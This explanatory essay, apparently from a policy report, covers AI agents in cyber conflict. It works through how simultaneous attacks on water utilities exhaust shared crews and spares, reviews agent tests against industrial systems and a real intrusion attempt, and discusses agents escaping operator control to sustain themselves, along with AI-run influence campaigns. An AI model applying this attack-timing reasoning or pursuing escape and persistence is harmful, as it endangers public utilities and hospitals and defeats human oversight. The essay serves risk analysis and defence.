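Six small water utilities each run one treatment plant. They all use the same contractor to restore a plant when its control system fails. The contractor has two crews, and a crew needs three days to restore a plant. The regional hospital gets its water from one of the six utilities, and its emergency plan is to have tankers bring water from the next town.

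If an attacker disrupts one plant, the outage lasts three days. Six such attacks a month apart cause 6 × 3 = 18 plant-days of outage. If all six plants fail on the same day and share two repair crews, the crews restore two plants by day 3, two more by day 6 and the last two by day 9, for a total of 36 plant-days. When *n* plants share *c* crews and *n* is a multiple of *c*, failing together multiplies the total outage by (*n*/*c* + 1)/2, which is 2 here.

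A shared supplier can make this worse. Suppose the company that makes the controllers keeps spares for two plants and needs 14 days to deliver more. If the attacks come a month apart, it restocks in time. After a simultaneous attack, the crews finish two plants on day 3, wait for parts until day 14, then finish two more on day 17 and the last two on day 20. The outages total 80 plant-days, more than four times the total from separate attacks on the same plants. The hospital's emergency plan also fails, because the next town has no water to spare.

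Utilities that plan for one failure at a time may buy the wrong protection. A third crew would cut the 80 plant-days only to 77, because it would also have to wait for parts. Spare controllers for all six plants would cut the total to 36 with the existing crews. But utilities that have never lost more than one plant at a time have never run out of spares, so they see no reason to buy more.

Replacing destroyed equipment can be slow even for a single victim. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an Israeli food producer whose engineers spent most of a week rebuilding a refrigeration system after an intruder destroyed its compressors. The new compressors did not match the old ones, so the engineers had to rework the whole system.

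To disrupt six plants on one day, an attacker needs working access to all six that day. If each route in has an independent 80 per cent chance of still working by then, the chance that all six work is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. An attacker who prepares access to ten plants and needs any six of them has about a 97 per cent chance. Because agents can wait using few resources, the HACCA report expects that states could hold more footholds and tolerate losing some.

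Extra footholds also give defenders more chances to discover the plan. If they have a 5 per cent chance of finding each one, they will find at least one of ten about 40 per cent of the time. A utility that finds an intruder could spoil the whole attack, but only if it warns the others as well as cleaning its own computers.

An attacker usually loses its access after a visible attack, because the victims start looking for it. To attack again, the agent needs a second way in that the repair crews missed. Crews under pressure to restore the water may well not look for one.

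Attackers have already disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. They are more like the separate attacks in the example than the simultaneous one.

### Tests of agents on industrial systems

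The example assumes that an agent can disrupt a plant once it is inside. Industrial machinery runs on specialised controllers, which differ from office computers and are often on a separate part of the network. Several tests in 2026 examined how well agents handle them.

No model completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, until May. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that an earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and The Decoder reports the same of GPT-5.5. Their failures were therefore poor evidence that they couldn't attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* makes clear that the newer version of Mythos Preview that completed the range did not have to break into the network first.

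The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built an imitation factory from real equipment, with hundreds of devices including controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. It set eight objectives, and the models met all of them. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a gateway with live connections to 14 industrial devices, so it could reach all of them from a single foothold.

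The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer might. Firewalls and network segmentation slowed them or blocked some actions, and a local setting once stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a person had to approve every exploit and every physical action, and the findings are preliminary. The test shows that models can find and operate unfamiliar machinery, but putting a factory out of action for weeks would require much more than moving a robotic arm.

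Frenos, a security company, tested planning separately from execution. It gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked for 2,520 complete attack plans. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time and the best open-weight model 36 per cent. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the scores. If open-weight models are that far behind, attackers who want help with industrial targets still depend on commercial models, whose providers can close their accounts.

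Adapting attacks to particular equipment also still takes specialists. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one controller model to another. The work took eight and a half hours and cost about $536 in model use, and the researchers repeatedly had to steer Claude away from false leads. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an AI system reached the top ten in a 48-hour industrial security contest, but the contest tested skills such as analysing malware and network traffic rather than attacking a running plant.

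In one real attack, an intruder who used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government bodies also broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey and tried to reach its control systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a gateway to those systems as a potentially critical target without being told to look for one. The attempt to get through the gateway failed, and investigators from the security company Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the control systems.

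Attackers most often lack knowledge of the machinery. Kaspersky, a security company, reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and called many attempts to interfere with machinery "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security explains that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will destroy a compressor requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering. An AI agent has been trained on more engineering text than most criminals have read. But it cannot easily test its plan on a real compressor, and a plan that leaves out one step may only trigger a safety shutdown.

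Defenders are also testing agents on these systems. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes researchers at KTH, a Swedish university, who trained a defensive agent on 14 days of traffic from a replica industrial network. The agent watches six traffic counts and resets machines when it infers an intrusion. It did almost as well as an agent that could see everything, but it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, and an attacking agent may behave differently. Resets can also interrupt the plant, so an attacker might cause an outage by triggering them.

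### Unintended escalation between nuclear-armed states

The HACCA report sets out two routes to catastrophe. Self-sustaining agents could escape their operators' control, or an agent could start a crisis between nuclear-armed states that neither wanted. Ee and colleagues describe both as highly uncertain. They do not expect agents to make states more willing to start a war deliberately, and they point out that no state treated NotPetya as grounds for war. Their argument about accidental escalation has four premises:

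1. Agents make attacks on military computers cheaper, so states carry out more of them.
2. Some of these attacks reach systems that nuclear forces depend on.
3. The victim mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a nuclear first strike.
4. The victim has to respond before anybody can correct the mistake.

More frequent attacks would matter even if each were very unlikely to cause a crisis. If each attack had a one in 100,000 chance of causing one, for example, 100 attacks a year would carry a 0.1 per cent risk and 1,000 about 1 per cent. But Ee and colleagues also think that if agents proved unreliable, the United States and China might limit them to narrow jobs or not use them at all. A government that distrusts its own agents would have good reason to keep them away from a nuclear rival's military networks.

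An attack could reach nuclear forces because they increasingly share satellites and communication networks with conventional forces. Senior American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems "fairly minimal" because the old equipment has few connections. Modernisation adds connections, so the risk is probably growing. The risk is also higher when the attacker is a less experienced state or a criminal group, which may not know what a military computer is connected to.

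A victim could easily mistake the purpose or source of such an intrusion. Spying on a system and sabotaging it require much the same access at first. If an agent escaped its operator's control or worked for criminals, the victim might blame a rival government.

The argument is weakest on time pressure. Ee and colleagues cite the 25 minutes that a Russian missile needs to reach the United States, but that limit applies only after a launch. A government that finds an intruder in its networks in peacetime has time to investigate and call the other side. It has much less time if the intrusion disables warning sensors or communications when both states already fear an attack. The United States and Russia extended their direct communications link to cyber incidents in 2013, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Kremlin indicated that the line was not in use.

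Accidental nuclear escalation requires an existing crisis as well as a misdirected agent. That makes it improbable in any given year, but the precautions are a small burden compared with the possible loss. The HACCA report recommends that states affirm that norms against attacking nuclear command systems also apply to agents. It also recommends that senior officials authorise high-risk operations.

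### Self-sustaining agents

The other route would require agents to find their own inference and survive attempts to remove them, which no agent is known to have done for long outside a test. Even if agents managed this, Ee and colleagues, who compare them to "roaches of the internet", think police and companies could keep their numbers stable.

Escaped agents would cause a catastrophe if their population grew or improved faster than defenders could respond. Training a leading model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion, and Ee and colleagues consider it implausible that escaped agents could train a better successor. The agents could improve their scaffolds much more cheaply, but AI companies can do the same. The HACCA report therefore predicts that escaped agents would reach highly destructive capabilities before AI companies do only under certain conditions, such as if the companies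 paused development.

Agents that run on captured computers would also have a reason to keep those computers working. An agent that shuts down a hospital attracts far more attention than one that slows down its imaging server at night. To do great damage, the population would probably need both the ability to survive and an objective that destruction would advance.

### Influence campaigns

An influence campaign tries to change what people believe or do, often through false accounts, without needing to break into anything. Such campaigns lasted for years before AI agents existed. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes how the network of pro-Russian influence groups, which had focused on supporting the war in Ukraine, has again become a global strategic asset with several covert campaigns.

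Running a convincing fake persona takes a lot of work. Someone has to remember what the persona told each acquaintance, answer replies for months, and rebuild the account after a platform removes it. Agents with memory could do this for every account at once. They could also see which messages get replies and adjust the whole campaign to fit, so the operator would only have to tell them which belief to promote.

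In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published evidence that somebody is trying to build such a system. According to TechRadar, a contractor was building a platform that managed more than 100,000 accounts and used virtual phones and automated agents to run thousands of fake personas. If each account used 10,000 tokens a day, the platform would need a billion tokens a day, which would cost between $100 and $25,000 at underground rates for stolen model access. Doing the same work by hand would take 2,000 employees if each could run 50 accounts.

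Most of the other evidence concerns people who use AI to produce material:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, includes four case studies of covert influence operations, one of them about China's "Cyber Special Operations".
- CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns* reports that pro-Russian campaigns cloned voices and fabricated clips to impersonate journalists.
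- ynet's *גוגל* describes Iranian operators who had models write detailed instructions for image generators, to create photorealistic people for social networks.
- Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

These cases show that states and contractors want the technology. Outsiders know very little about whether the campaigns changed anybody's opinion. A hundred thousand accounts may have almost no human readers, or mostly reach people who already agree with them. Agents can increase the number of messages without increasing the time people have for reading them.

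Small effects are also hard to measure. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two randomly chosen groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 51 per cent support at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Outside an experiment, they would also have to separate the campaign's effect from the effects of everything else its readers saw. One percentage point can decide a close election, so a campaign could change the result without anyone being able to prove it.

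### Why past cyber operations achieved so little

Cyber attacks have a poor record of achieving strategic goals. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's several thousand centrifuges and delayed its nuclear programme but did not stop it. Russia launched an unprecedented number of cyber attacks when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the most consequential one disrupted military satellite communications only briefly, and Ukrainian forces switched to other channels. Missiles and artillery did far more damage. The HACCA report also cites a finding by the political scientists Valeriano and Jensen that cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 won political concessions only 4 per cent of the time, usually alongside sanctions or military threats.

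This record has several causes. A destructive attack needs detailed preparation for one target, and a software update can undo that preparation. Attackers can also expose themselves by accident. Intruders who used malware called TRITON to take over safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant were discovered after they unintentionally shut the plant down twice. Many plants also have mechanical protections, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. When an attack does cause damage, victims repair it. States that could do worse hold back because they fear retaliation. They also can't easily use hidden access as a threat, because proving they have it helps the victim remove it.

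Agents weaken only some of these limits:

| Limit | Does it depend on the attacker's labour? | What agents could change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping access to many networks | Yes | Make it much cheaper, though defenders can still find each foothold |
| Tailoring an attack and updating it | Mostly | Do more of the work, with specialist help on unfamiliar equipment |
| Knowing how machinery fails | Partly | Supply engineering knowledge, but not physical tests |
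| Mechanical safety devices | No | Nothing |
| Recovery | No, it depends on the victim's labour | Exhaust shared crews and parts through simultaneous attacks |
| Secrecy, which makes threats hard to prove | No | Very little |
| Restraint by states | No | Give similar abilities to groups with less to lose |
| Limited public attention | No | Very little |

The war in Ukraine is hard to interpret because several of these limits applied at once. The HACCA report attributes Russia's poor results partly to a shortage of people skilled enough to keep up a fast pace of attacks, and agents could relieve that shortage. But Ukraine also had strong allied support and adapted quickly, and Russia coordinated its cyber units poorly with its army. If labour was the main obstacle, a similar campaign run by agents could do much more damage. If Ukraine's preparation mattered more, agents would mostly cause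 more short outages. A short outage is still dangerous for a hospital whose water supplier shares two repair crews with five other utilities.
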